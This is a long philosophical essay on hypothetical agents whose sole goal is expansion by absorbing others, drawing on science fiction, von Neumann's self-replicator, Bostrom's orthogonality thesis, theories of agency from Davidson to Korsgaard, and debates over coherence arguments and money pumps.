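# Agents whose only goal is to expand by absorbing others: agency, goal stability and intelligence

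## What is an agent that wants only to expand by absorbing others?

An agent that wants only to expand by absorbing others is a hypothetical entity whose only goal is to spread by taking over other systems, either by copying itself into them or by making them part of itself. It might learn, bargain or fight, but only as a means of spreading. Nobody has found or built an entity that clearly fits this description. Viruses and cancers spread, but it is doubtful that they want anything. The idea comes mostly from science fiction and from philosophical writing about possible minds, where it serves as an extreme example of a mind with very simple goals.

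### Examples

Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* features "hegemonising swarms", self-replicating entities that got out of control somewhere and began turning all the matter of the galaxy into copies of themselves (quoted in Letson, 2010, *Russell Letson reviews Iain M. Banks*). The Borg of *Star Trek* are cyborgs who share one collective mind. They inject their captives with microscopic machines, fit them with implants and add their knowledge to the collective's. After absorbing the starship captain Jean-Luc Picard, they use what he knows to destroy a fleet.

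The mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine on paper in the 1940s. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) takes that work as a starting point for asking which physical systems can replicate. Von Neumann's machine has three parts: a tape that describes the machine, a constructor that can build whatever a tape describes, and a copier that duplicates tapes. The constructor reads the tape and builds a second machine without a tape. The copier then duplicates the tape and gives the copy to the new machine, which can reproduce in the same way. The tape is thus used twice, first as instructions to follow and then as something to copy. Errors in the tape pass to later machines, so a line of machines could in principle evolve.

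Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, who writes about consciousness, gives a more philosophical version in the Qualia Research Institute's *Wireheading Done Right*. He defines a "pure replicator" as an intelligence "indifferent towards the valence of its conscious states and those of others", where valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Such an intelligence devotes all its resources to surviving and reproducing, even if it suffers continuously. It closely resembles the "locusts" in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's writing on competition between values. Gómez-Emilsson deliberately avoided a definition based on natural selection, which would include everything that evolved, even the many animals that care a great deal about pleasure and pain.

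### Agents, goals and replicators

An agent is a system that acts for goals of its own, though philosophers dispute what this requires. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means to something else. The Borg in *Star Trek* say that they seek perfection, and in one episode they pass over a species, the Kazon, as unworthy of assimilation. If what they say is true, they expand in order to become perfect, so expansion is an instrumental goal for them. Passing over the Kazon would not be enough to show this, because an agent that cared only about spreading might also leave a neighbour alone if absorbing it took more resources than it provided.

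In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagined artificial intelligences that care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, computing digits of pi or maximising the number of paperclips. An agent that cares only about its own spread would likewise have a single final goal. Bostrom also noted that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations at all, these may need to be tied into the way it makes decisions. A sentence about conquest stored in a machine's memory would not be a goal of the machine if the machine never used it to make decisions.

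A utility function describes what an agent wants by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *The Universal Plot*, used one to define his concept of a pure replicator more precisely. Suppose an intelligence must choose a system, such as a brain or a computer, to do a job. Let *e* be how efficiently the system does the job under the physical constraints, and *v* the valence of the system's states while it works. The intelligence assigns each system a utility *U*(*e*, *v*) and picks the one with the highest expected utility over the inputs the system will have to process. If the intelligence is altruistic, *U* goes down when the system suffers and up when it is happy, whereas a pure replicator's *U* doesn't depend on *v*.

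The formula captures the indifference well enough but leaves out replication, since an intelligence that wanted only to compute digits of pi would ignore *v* in the same way. The wish to spread must be added as a further condition, which Gómez-Emilsson states in words but not in the formula. He leaves open whether pure replicators would feel anything, because that depends on whether conscious states are useful for processing information.

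The label also covers very different things, so it helps to distinguish three cases. In the same essay, he says genes are presumably pure replicators, though a gene is not an intelligence and has no conscious states to be indifferent to.

A **bare replicator** spreads, or is copied by other machinery, without representing any goal. A system represents a goal, in this sense, if it has an inner state that stands for an outcome and guides what the system does. Von Neumann's machine is a bare replicator because its tape contains instructions for building the machine, but nothing in it stands for the outcome "more machines".

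An **expansion maximiser** is a planner whose only final goal is its own spread. It estimates how much each course of action would make it spread, and takes the one with the highest estimate.

An **assimilator** is an expansion maximiser that spreads by absorbing other minds and some of what they contain. The Borg come close, except that they also seek perfection.

A bare replicator and an expansion maximiser could look much alike from outside. *Aggressive Self-replicating Swarm*, an entry in Orion's Arm, an online encyclopedia of a fictional future, describes a swarm of sentient machines bent on turning as much of the universe as possible into copies of itself. The entry names grey goo, the runaway microscopic replicators that the engineer K. Eric Drexler described in 1986, as the nonsentient equivalent. Both would leave the same trail of converted planets, which would reveal little about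 what made it. Sentience does not quite separate replicators from maximisers, since a planner might feel nothing. Banks's swarms could be either, because "ran out of control" is compatible with both a plan to fill the galaxy and the absence of any plan.

### What absorbing can mean

Suppose an expansion maximiser finds a mining robot whose goal is to stockpile nickel. It could melt the robot down and use the metal. It could keep the robot and its mining skills but overwrite its goal, so that it mines to help the maximiser expand. Or it could take the robot's mind into its own, including the robot's memories of where the nickel is, its techniques, and perhaps some of its preferences.

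An agent could melt a robot down, overwrite its goal or incorporate its mind, and people would call all three absorption. Melting the robot down destroys its mind and gives the agent raw material. Overwriting its goal keeps its abilities but discards the purpose they served. Neither requires the agent's own mind to change. But if the agent incorporates the robot's mind, the robot's knowledge and judgement have some influence on what the combined mind thinks. If that includes anything that bears on goals, the agent's own goals could change.

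A system does not need a goal to absorb others in the first of these ways, or in something like the second. Prions, for example, are misfolded proteins that spread without any planning, by turning normal proteins they touch into the misfolded form.

### What counts as expansion

"Expand as much as possible" sounds like a complete instruction. It isn't, because it does not say what there should be more of. At least three answers are available:

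- A **resource objective** counts the matter and energy under the entity's control.
- A **copy objective** counts copies of the entity, whatever those copies want.
- A **goal-sharing objective** counts only systems that have the same goal, whatever they are made of and however they came about.

Imagine that the entity has time for just one of three projects. It can mine an asteroid, which brings 1,000 tonnes under its control, and build one faithful copy from the ore to look after the place. It can turn out 100 copies of one tonne each in a hurry, with the result that the copying garbles the goal in 90 of them. Or it can convert 40 foreign robots of five tonnes each by overwriting their goals. These are the gains from each project, counting the garbled copies generously as still under its control:

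| Project | Matter (tonnes) | Copies | Systems with the same goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine the asteroid | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy in a hurry | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Convert the foreign robots | 200 | 0 | 40 |

An entity with the resource objective mines the asteroid. With the copy objective, it copies itself hurriedly and accepts that the copies' goals are garbled. With the goal-sharing objective, it converts the robots, even though none of them resembles it. A compromise is also hard to find. Comparing the projects in pairs by the majority of the columns gives no overall winner, because mining beats conversion, conversion beats hurried copying, and hurried copying beats mining. A compromise would need an exchange rate between tonnes, copies and converts. The word "expansion" does not define one or settle whether a copy that lasts a day counts as much as one that lasts a million years.

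Each objective also depends on a notion that has to be defined. The resource objective requires a definition of control and of where the entity ends. If the entity has made a thousand copies that conflict with one another, it is unclear which matter belongs to which of them. The copy objective requires a standard of likeness. A copy with a better engine is presumably still a copy, but after enough improvements it stops being one. The goal-sharing objective is the strangest of the three because it refers to itself: the goal is that there be more systems with this same goal. This is not a contradiction (a chain letter likewise contains little more than a request to copy it), but the entity needs some way to recognise its own goal in a system that may be built quite differently.

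Bostrom remarks that it would be easier to create an artificial intelligence with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. Of the three expansion objectives, the resource objective may well be simple in this sense, if "control" can be defined precisely. The other two seem less simple than their short descriptions suggest.

### Keeping the same goal

Goal stability means that a final goal persists through learning, self-modification, copying and merging. A goal can be stable in one individual but unstable across successive copies, or the reverse.

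Suppose, as von Neumann did not, that his machine is a planner whose tape also states its goal, and that nothing in a machine's life can alter this goal. Each machine then keeps its goal for life, but an error in copying the tape gives the next machine a slightly different one. After enough errors, the newest machine may have a goal quite unlike the first machine's. This kind of accumulated change in a copied feature is called drift when selection does not hold the feature in place. Now suppose instead that a factory makes every machine from one master tape that never changes, and that the machines' goals change with experence after they leave. Every generation then starts with the same goal, although no individual keeps it.

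When an assimilator merges with another mind, it may be unclear whether the result is the old individual with additions or a new one with two parents.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the same agent. Bostrom suggests that software agents able to duplicate themselves, swap memories and change their personalities might be better told apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. He calls the units counted this way "teleological threads". A copy with a changed goal is no longer part of the thread, even if it is exact in every other respect, but it is still a success under the copy objective. An entity with that objective could therefore do very well by its own standard while fewer and fewer of its copies cared about copying.

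### Four separate questions

Is such an entity an agent, or only a process that spreads? Would its goal stay the same as it copies itself and absorbs others? Does it need intelligence, and would its intelligence be genuine? How does it differ from minds with several aims?

Agency, goal stability and intelligence have to be established separately. An agent can plan well and still copy itself carelessly, so its copies may not keep its goal. Faithful copying isn't evidence of agency, since a growing crystal repeats its pattern in each new layer without wanting anything.

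By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He allows for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. If the thesis is right, we can infer very little about how intelligent an entity is from the fact that it wants only to spread. A combination that is possible in principle may still be hard to build or may not last.

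Orion's Arm loosely classes some conquering human empires with its swarms, and Letson picks out a line in Banks's novel to the effect that even the politest civilisation is "just a hegswarm with a sense of proportion". A civilisation and a swarm might both be agents, equally intelligent and with equally stable goals, so the sense of proportion would have to come from something else, presumably the other things the civilisation cares about. Counting activities would not reveal this difference, because an agent that wants only to expand could trade, keep its promises and study its neighbours' music for as long as these things helped it to spread. An observer might have to wait until one of them stopped helping to find out that the agent had never cared about any of them.

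## Is a single goal enough to make something an agent?

An entity whose only goal is to spread could still be an agent, because no major philosophical account of agency sets a minimum number of goals. The accounts differ on what else a system needs for its behaviour to count as action. "Thin" accounts require little more than wants and beliefs that cause or explain the behaviour. "Thick" accounts add further conditions, such as plans, an attitude to one's own desires, or a body that the system itself maintains. An entity that only wants to spread meets the thin conditions almost by definition. It may not meet the thick ones, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with having only one goal.

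### Wants and beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* defines an agent very broadly, as a being with the capacity to act. According to the theory philosophers usually treat as standard, behaviour is intentional action if the agent's mental states cause it.

Donald Davidson gave this theory its best-known form in 1963. He argued that to act intentionally is to do something because of a desire, or a similar attitude in favour of a certain kind of action, and a belief that one's action is of that kind. For example, a woman flips a switch because she wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do so. Her desire and belief both justify the action from her point of view and cause it.

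An agent's desire and belief have to cause its action in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the man to fall, but he did not drop him intentionally. The same kind of accident could happen to an expansion maximiser if its processor overheated while working out how many copies to launch, and the fault set off the launcher. The maximiser's desire to spread would have helped cause the launch, but the launch would not be its action.

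Von Neumann's machine builds another machine because of what is on its tape, but it has no desires or beliefs, so on Davidson's theory it does not act. An expansion maximiser wants to spread and has estimates of what would make it spread. If the estimates count as beliefs, it acts whenever that desire and those beliefs together lead it to do something. One desire is enough, because each action needs only one desire behind it, and the same desire can be behind every action. It is less clear that the maximiser has beliefs, because Davidson thought that only creatures with language have any. The Borg use language, so they would qualify, but a maximiser that never communicated with anyone might not.

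Daniel Dennett's account depends less on what happens inside the system. Taking what he called the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as rational. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. In Dennett's view, a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour this way. He used a lectern to show why a few correct predictions are not enough. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it thinks it is in the best possible place, but we already knew it would stay there.

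Someone who knows how grey goo copies itself can predict that it will spread wherever it finds raw material, and saying that the goo wants to spread adds little. An expansion maximiser that came to a wall might dig under it, bribe its owner or wait for it to collapse. An observer could anticipate such moves from the maximiser's goal and beliefs, without understanding its circuits. Having one goal makes this easier, since the observer does not have to guess how the maximiser would weigh one desire against another. But Dennett drew no sharp line, and he allowed that even a thermostat qualifies in a small way, so some bare replicators might too.

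### Plans

Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are more than combinations of desires and beliefs. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Tuesday stops weighing whether to go, works out how to get to the airport, and turns down invitations that clash with the trip. People need such plans because they cannot reconsider everything at every moment and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

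An expansion maximiser compares courses of action but may never settle on one, in which case it has no plans in Bratman's sense. Suppose it sends a probe to mine a comet but compares all its options from scratch every second. The probe keeps going only because continuing comes out best each time.

A maximiser with limited computing power would do better to settle on plans and reopen them only when something important changed. With unlimited computing power, it would have much less need to do so. The number of goals makes no difference, because an agent with twenty goals could also replan from scratch every second. Bratman thought that planning agents are only one kind of agent, so a maximiser without plans would still be an agent, but of a simpler kind.

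### Endorsing the only desire one has

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) argued that desires about desires distinguish a person from other creatures that have desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might have a second-order desire to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, without wanting to take it. A *second-order volition* is stronger, because it is a wish for a certain desire to be the one that moves one to act.

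A creature that has desires but no second-order volitions is a *wanton*. Suppose two addicts both want to take a drug, also want to refrain, and always give in. One hates the craving and wants to act on the desire to refrain. The other does not care which desire he acts on, so he is a wanton. A wanton can reason very well about how to get what it wants, so it need not be stupid or impulsive.

An expansion maximiser may plan its spread brilliantly and never consider whether it wants to be moved by the desire to spread. It would then seem to be what Frankfurt calls a wanton, which he counts as an agent but not as a person.

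The maximiser is a wanton because it does not reflect on its desire, not because it has only one. The wanton addict has at least two conflicting desires and is still a wanton, so having several is not enough to avoid being one. If the maximiser had an accurate picture of itself, it could predict that it would spread less if a love of music moved it instead, and so prefer that the desire to spread keep moving it. It would then have a second-order volition, although it would still have only one final goal. Its reason for the preference may seem shallow, but Frankfurt puts no restriction on the reasons for a second-order volition, which can even be capricious.

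The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire, and that it is unclear why it should have any special authority in determining what the agent really wants. The objection applies to people as well, but it is a particular problem for the maximiser. Someone who loves both her work and her children can ask whether her ambition is good for her children, but the maximiser has only one goal, so it can judge its desire to spread only by whether having that desire helps it to spread.

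The other complication is that the same essay also defines a person as a being for whom freedom of the will can be a problem. This excludes any superhuman beings whose wills are *necessarily* free. A maximiser might be such a being if its one desire always moved it and it could only ever want to be moved by that desire. It would then be neither a wanton nor a person, and here having a single goal does seem to matter. An assimilator is more likely to have trouble with its will. If it absorbed a mind that loved music and found itself composing when it wanted to be conquering, it would be like the unwilling addict.

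Christine Korsgaard thinks agency requires more than endorsement. In her view, a movement is an action only if it comes from the agent as a whole, and a self-conscious agent has to make itself into a whole by choosing the principles it acts on. She counts other animals as agents too, because their instincts supply the principles that self-conscious agents have to choose. Her theory is a form of constitutivism, the view that the standards for good action follow from what action is. Berdini criticises and extends the theory in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed*.

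Korsgaard takes an example from Plato's *Republic* which suggests that a single goal doesn't automatically make an agent whole. In the tyrannical soul, one obsession has enslaved everything else, though the person may look unified from outside. The comparison only works for an agent with other wishes that its main goal overrules. A human tyrant has such wishes, but a pure expansion maximiser has none. An assimilator might have many, if the preferences of the minds it absorbed were still active in it.

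The principles are a harder test. Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that a self-conscious agent must act on principles that it could will as laws for everyone. "Absorb whatever you can" is a poor candidate, since any maximiser that willed it would be inviting others to absorb it. With a goal-sharing objective it might not mind, provided that whoever absorbed it had the same goal. It would presumably object to a system that wanted only nickel. (Michael Smith has also argued that ideal agents respect other agents, by a different route.)

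A reflective expansion maximiser could agree that it is not an agent by Korsgaard's standard and carry on expanding. David Enoch pointed out in 2006 that someone could be content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aims agency is supposed to bring.

### Whose goal is it?

Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have mostly started from human intentional action, and that this makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from the cell instead. They require an agent to meet three conditions:

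- **Individuality:** the system itself, and not an observer, marks off what belongs to it from what does not.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its dealings with its environment.
- **Normativity:** it regulates those dealings by norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

Gas in a container meets none of the three conditions. A person with Parkinson's is an individual, and the tremors originate inside that person, but they serve no norm, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten's need for warmth is met, but the mother is the active one. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

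The asymmetry condition needs some care, because physical interaction runs both ways. Let *S* be the state of the system, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the set of conditions under which they interact. Each state changes in a way that depends on both:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Nothing in these two equations makes either side the agent. The difference comes from a third equation, which holds only during some interval of time:

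Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), where *p* is one of the conditions in *Q*

The system sometimes changes how it interacts with its environment. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way, but the diver used her muscles to start the fall.

In Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition, an agent is a network of processes that depend on and enable one another, each of which would run down if cut off from the rest. The agent adjusts its interaction with its environment in ways that help to keep some of these processes going. Von Neumann's machine does not qualify, because it builds other machines but does nothing to maintain itself. A bacterium qualifies even if it is a bare replicator, representing no goal. An expansion maximiser running on computers that engineers power and repair would probably not qualify, however well it planned. But the definition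 does not require metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that habits or patterns of brain activity might form networks of the right kind, so a program might conceivably do so too. Their account and Davidson's each count some things as agents that the other excludes.

Even if a maximiser maintained itself, its norm should come from what it needs to continue, but its goal is to spread. A maximiser whose goal is to make copies of itself would burn itself up if that produced a hundred copies, though this would do nothing for its own continuation. Perhaps the agent is then the whole family of copies, if they depend on one another closely enough.

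The other difficulty is that regulation may have to come from the system as a whole, a requirement Barandiaran and colleagues add with some hesitation. A part that enforces a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest acts on the system like an outside constraint. The obvious way to keep an expansion maximiser's goal stable is to put it in a module that nothing else can alter. On this account, the goal belongs less to the agent the better it is protected from the rest of the system.

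Hamidi and Deacon (2026) raise the same worry about ownership in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise a number, called the reward, that an engineer defines. They argue that such a program's norms come from the engineer, so it can hardly have agency of its own. Adding a drive such as curiosity only gives it another human-designed goal. Animals seem to have a better claim to their own goals, since their rewards come from bodily needs such as keeping warm. Evolution is the usual explanation for those needs, but it cannot be the final one, because it has no goals to pass on and can only begin once there are things that survive and copy themselves.

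Hamidi and Deacon look for the beginnings of agency in a simpler chemical system, the autogen. It combines two processes, one in which catalysts help to produce one another and one in which molecules assemble themselves into a container. Either process alone would use itself up. When the two are combined, the container holds the catalysts in place and the catalysts produce material for the container, so the system can rebuild itself after damage. Because it can succeed or fail at persisting, it has a norm that nobody supplied. Hamidi and Deacon present this kind of self-maintenance as necessary but not sufficient for human agency, which they do not claim to have explained.

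Their argument shows that we can't infer that a lineage's goal is to spread just because it evolved to spread. I doubt that it shows much about goals that came from somewhere else, since a person's hunger came from evolution and is still their own.

 

They could reply that a hungry person also has a body to keep alive, and so has something at stake. By that standard, an expansion maximiser comes closer to owning its goal than a machine that counts sand, because Hamidi and Deacon take persisting through replication to be the ultimate goal of living agents. The match is imperfect because organisms, they argue, have to replicate only well enough to continue, whereas the maximiser's goal is to spread as much as it can.

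López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that self-maintenance is still not agency. They separate four conditions that other writers often run together:

- **Autonomy:** a system regenerates the structures that keep it going.
- **Goal-directedness:** its organisation favours states in which it can survive.
- **Agency:** it adjusts its dealings with its environment in the light of possible futures, using internal machinery that it produces and revises itself.
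- **Open-endedness:** it can remake the range of things that matter to it, including its norms.

López-Díaz and Gershenson count the 2009 definition among those that are too permissive, because flames, hurricanes and thermostats also settle into stable states. This seems unfair, since a thermostat's target comes from its owner, so it already fails the normativity condition, and a flame does not regulate its supply of fuel. Their demand for anticipation does add something, though. Under it, a cell that only corrected disturbances after they happened would meet the conditions for autonomy and goal-directedness without being an agent. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still traces agency back to self-maintaining protocells.

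An expansion maximiser anticipates by definition, since it chooses actions by estimating what will happen. It would still not count as an agent if engineers had fixed what it can sense and how it predicts, but it would if it built and revised its own sensors and models. It would not have to revise its goal, because that is part of open-endedness, which agency does not require.

### One agent or many?

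An entity that absorbs others can still be one individual, even though it keeps moving its boundary. Animals also move theirs whenever they eat or grow, and Barandiaran and colleagues treat individuality as something a system has to keep producing.

Their network test gives different results depending on how the maximiser absorbs the nickel-mining robot. If the maximiser melts the robot down, the metal becomes part of the same network. If it overwrites the robot's goal and leaves it to run and repair itself, the robot is a separate individual with the same goal. Distance also tends to produce separate individuals. Suppose the maximiser has a base at one star and a station at another, four light years away, so a question and its answer take eight years. If the station's parts wear out within a year, it has to repair itself without waiting for instructions. Once it can maintain itself without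 the base, there are two agents, unless each still needs the other for something less frequent, such as a rare part every fifty years.

Cases where minds merge are harder to judge. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) describes a similar problem in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Some methods identify patterns at each moment separately and then have to match them across moments. When two gliders collide and a glider comes out, these methods do not determine whether it is one of the originals.

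Biehl proposes to judge whole histories instead. A pattern spread over space and time counts as one entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. For example, if two parts each occur in 10% of histories and occur together in 5%, finding one raises the probability of the other from 10% to 50%, so the two count as one entity. For larger patterns, he checks every way of dividing them and uses the weakest result. Soap bubbles also pass, so the test identifies entities, not specifically agents.

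Identity over time matters because a goal is expressed through a series of actions, and the same entity has to perform them all. If each merger ends one entity and begins another, there is only a succession of entities, each of which absorbs one neighbour and ceases to exist, so no single entity absorbs the galaxy.

The table shows whether each of the three cases meets the conditions of each account. A case that fails Bratman's conditions is ruled out only as a planning agent, and one that fails Frankfurt's is ruled out as a person.

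| Account | Bare replicator | Expansion maximiser | Assimilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Fails: no desires or beliefs | Passes if its estimates count as beliefs | Passes on the same condition |
| Dennett | Passes weakly at most | Passes easily | Passes, but mixed preferences could make it harder to predict |
| Bratman | Fails | Passes if it settles on plans and keeps to them | Passes on the same condition |
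| Frankfurt | Fails: no desires, so not even a wanton | A wanton unless it endorses its desire; possibly no person even then | The same, but absorbed desires could leave it with a will it does not want |
| Korsgaard | Fails | Perhaps an agent as animals are; probably fails if self-conscious | Probably fails, especially if it overrules the minds inside it |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Passes if, like a bacterium, it maintains and regulates itself | Passes if it does the same and its norms are its own | Passes on the same conditions, if it remains one network |
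| Hamidi and Deacon | Meets the minimum if it rebuilds itself | Fails if its norms are all borrowed | Fails if its norms are all borrowed |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson | Fails without anticipation | Passes if it makes and revises its own means of anticipating | Passes on the same condition, if it maintains what it absorbs |

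## How can a goal be told from a mere tendency to spread?

The best evidence that a spreading entity has a goal is that it changes its behavior when a different behavior would make it spread more. A history of absorbing others is weaker evidence, since grey goo could have the same history. Consistent choices are also weak evidence, although many writers have treated consistency as the defining feature of an agent.

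### Consistent choices

Decision theorists often describe an agent as maximising expected utility. It multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. In the 1940s von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing machine, and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this description fits an agent if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The conditions apply to lotteries, which yield each outcome with a known probability. For any lotteries X, Y and Z:

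- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

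An agent whose preferences are not transitive can lose what it has by repeatedly switching among the same options. An entity that compares the asteroid, the hurried copies and the foreign robots by majority has such preferences, because whichever project it has, it prefers one of the others.

The entity starts with the right to mine the asteroid and 10 units of fuel. A trader charges it 1 unit to swap mining for hurried copying, 1 unit to swap copying for conversion, and 1 unit to swap conversion for mining. It now has the mining right again, but only 7 units of fuel. If it values each improvement at more than 1 unit, it will make the same trades again and lose more fuel, a pattern philosophers call a money pump.

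The money pump fails against an entity that ranks the projects by a single count. If it counts tonnes, it ranks mining first and refuses the opening swap. Counting copies would protect it just as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. There are at least six consistent ways to rank them, and any of these would stop someone from paying for a series of swaps that ends with the topping they started with.

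However, an entity that ranks outcomes by a single count does not necessarily meet all four conditions. Suppose it judges each gamble by the fewest copies it could yield. It prefers a guaranteed 100 copies to a guaranteed 50. But it is indifferent between a coin toss for 100 copies or none and a coin toss for 50 or none, because both could yield nothing. This violates Independence. It would meet all four conditions if it ranked gambles by the average number of copies they yield.

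### Why consistency proves little

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, if the function can rate whole histories of the world. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that we can always suppose an agent rates the history that actually happened above every other. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches, with a utility function that returns 1 for whatever it does. The entity in the money pump may also be getting exactly what it wants, if it wants to make three swaps and lose three units of fuel.

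The AI researcher Rohin Shah concluded that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument: every behaviour maximises some utility function, but not every behaviour is goal-directed. The comment's author accepts this reasoning but thinks it misses an important connection between the two. Grace disagrees with Shah and argues that coherence still creates some pressure towards goals.

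One way to make the idea stricter is to let the utility function depend only on the state of the world, such as how many copies exist, and not on how that state came about. Using resources only to return to the starting state is then a waste. But grey goo would pass this test easily, because it turns raw material into goo and never turns goo back.

Natural selection could produce the same consistency. *Agency and Coherence*, an openly speculative post, imagines a population of replicators with random reflexes for changing their surroundings. Some turn situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Others avoid such cycles, so they reach useful situations more reliably and leave more descendants. After enough generations, most of the population might behave coherently, even though no replicator ever represented a goal.

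Selection need not remove every inconsistency. One reader of the post compared a flawless replicator with one that makes an error on 1% of its steps but takes 1% less time per step. The faster one wins more often than not on tasks of up to 68 steps, because its chance of completing 68 steps without an error is 0.99⁶⁸, or just over half.

### Does an agent have to be coherent?

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that, contrary to what writers on AI have often claimed, no theorem shows that agents are liable to choose *dominated* strategies unless they maximise expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.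 The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Money pump arguments have assumptions of their own, and Thornley focuses on one of them, Completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

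An expanding entity could also have gaps in its preferences if it cared about both tonnes and copies but had no exchange rate between them. Suppose it has no preference between 1,000 tonnes and 100 copies, or between 990 tonnes and 100 copies, though it prefers 1,000 tonnes to 990. It might swap 1,000 tonnes for the copies, then swap the copies for 990 tonnes, losing 10 tonnes for nothing in return.

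Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. After giving up 1,000 tonnes, the entity refuses the 990 and keeps the copies. This is consistent with its preferences, since it never preferred 990 tonnes to the copies. His general proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Under those assumptions, the policy protects it from every money pump for Completeness, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

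Several readers objected to the title, saying that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is surely a theorem about coherence in some sense. Thornley answered that people could use the label as they liked, but the claim about dominated strategies would still be unproven. Another reader pointed out that the policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and that it could perhaps use that memory for something better.

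The policy itself also had a problem. If an agent turned down X for a gamble and the gamble went badly, the policy would stop it from accepting something slightly worse than X, even if that was much better than what it now had. Thornley agreed, and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option.

The most important objection here is that decision theory is only about outward behaviour. An agent that remembers and follows its past choices may look from outside as if its preferences were complete. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. This agent is wasting its money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades, so we have to say what it cares about before we can call its behaviour wasteful.

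This limits what we can learn about a spreader from its consistency. We can't use its losses to find out whether it cares about anything. And if Thornley is right, it could have a real goal of spreading in two senses that it cannot compare, without maximising any utility function.

### Comparing predictions

Another test is whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than a set of reactions does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that makes this comparison. It describes a *device* by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by what it is trying to achieve.

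A falling stone is better described as a device than as an agent, because saying that it wants to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the target". The Go program AlphaGo contained a network that played well by only reacting to positions, without searching ahead, but "it wants to win" is still a far simpler description of that network than a list of its internal settings.

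Let *G* be the probability that the agent model gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* the probability that the device model gave to it. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Suppose a spreader keeps coming to forks where one host is close by and a longer route leads to twenty. Under the agent model, it wants as many hosts as possible and takes the longer route with probability 0.9. Under the device model, it usually takes the nearest host and takes the longer route with probability 0.1. Each longer route it takes multiplies the odds that it is an agent by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the odds start even, three longer routes raise them to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. Three choices of the nearest host make the odds 729 to 1 against.

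These odds depend on the observer's starting odds. Someone who started at 1,000 to 1 against agency would still think a device slightly more likely than an agent after three detours, at 1,000 to 729.

These probabilities also depend on which device the observer had in mind. A microbe that moves towards the strongest smell would also take the detour, since twenty hosts smell stronger than one. If the device model included this rule, it too might give the detour a probability of 0.9, and three detours would be no evidence either way. Choosing the nearer host could also be misleading, because a careful planner might avoid a dangerous detour.

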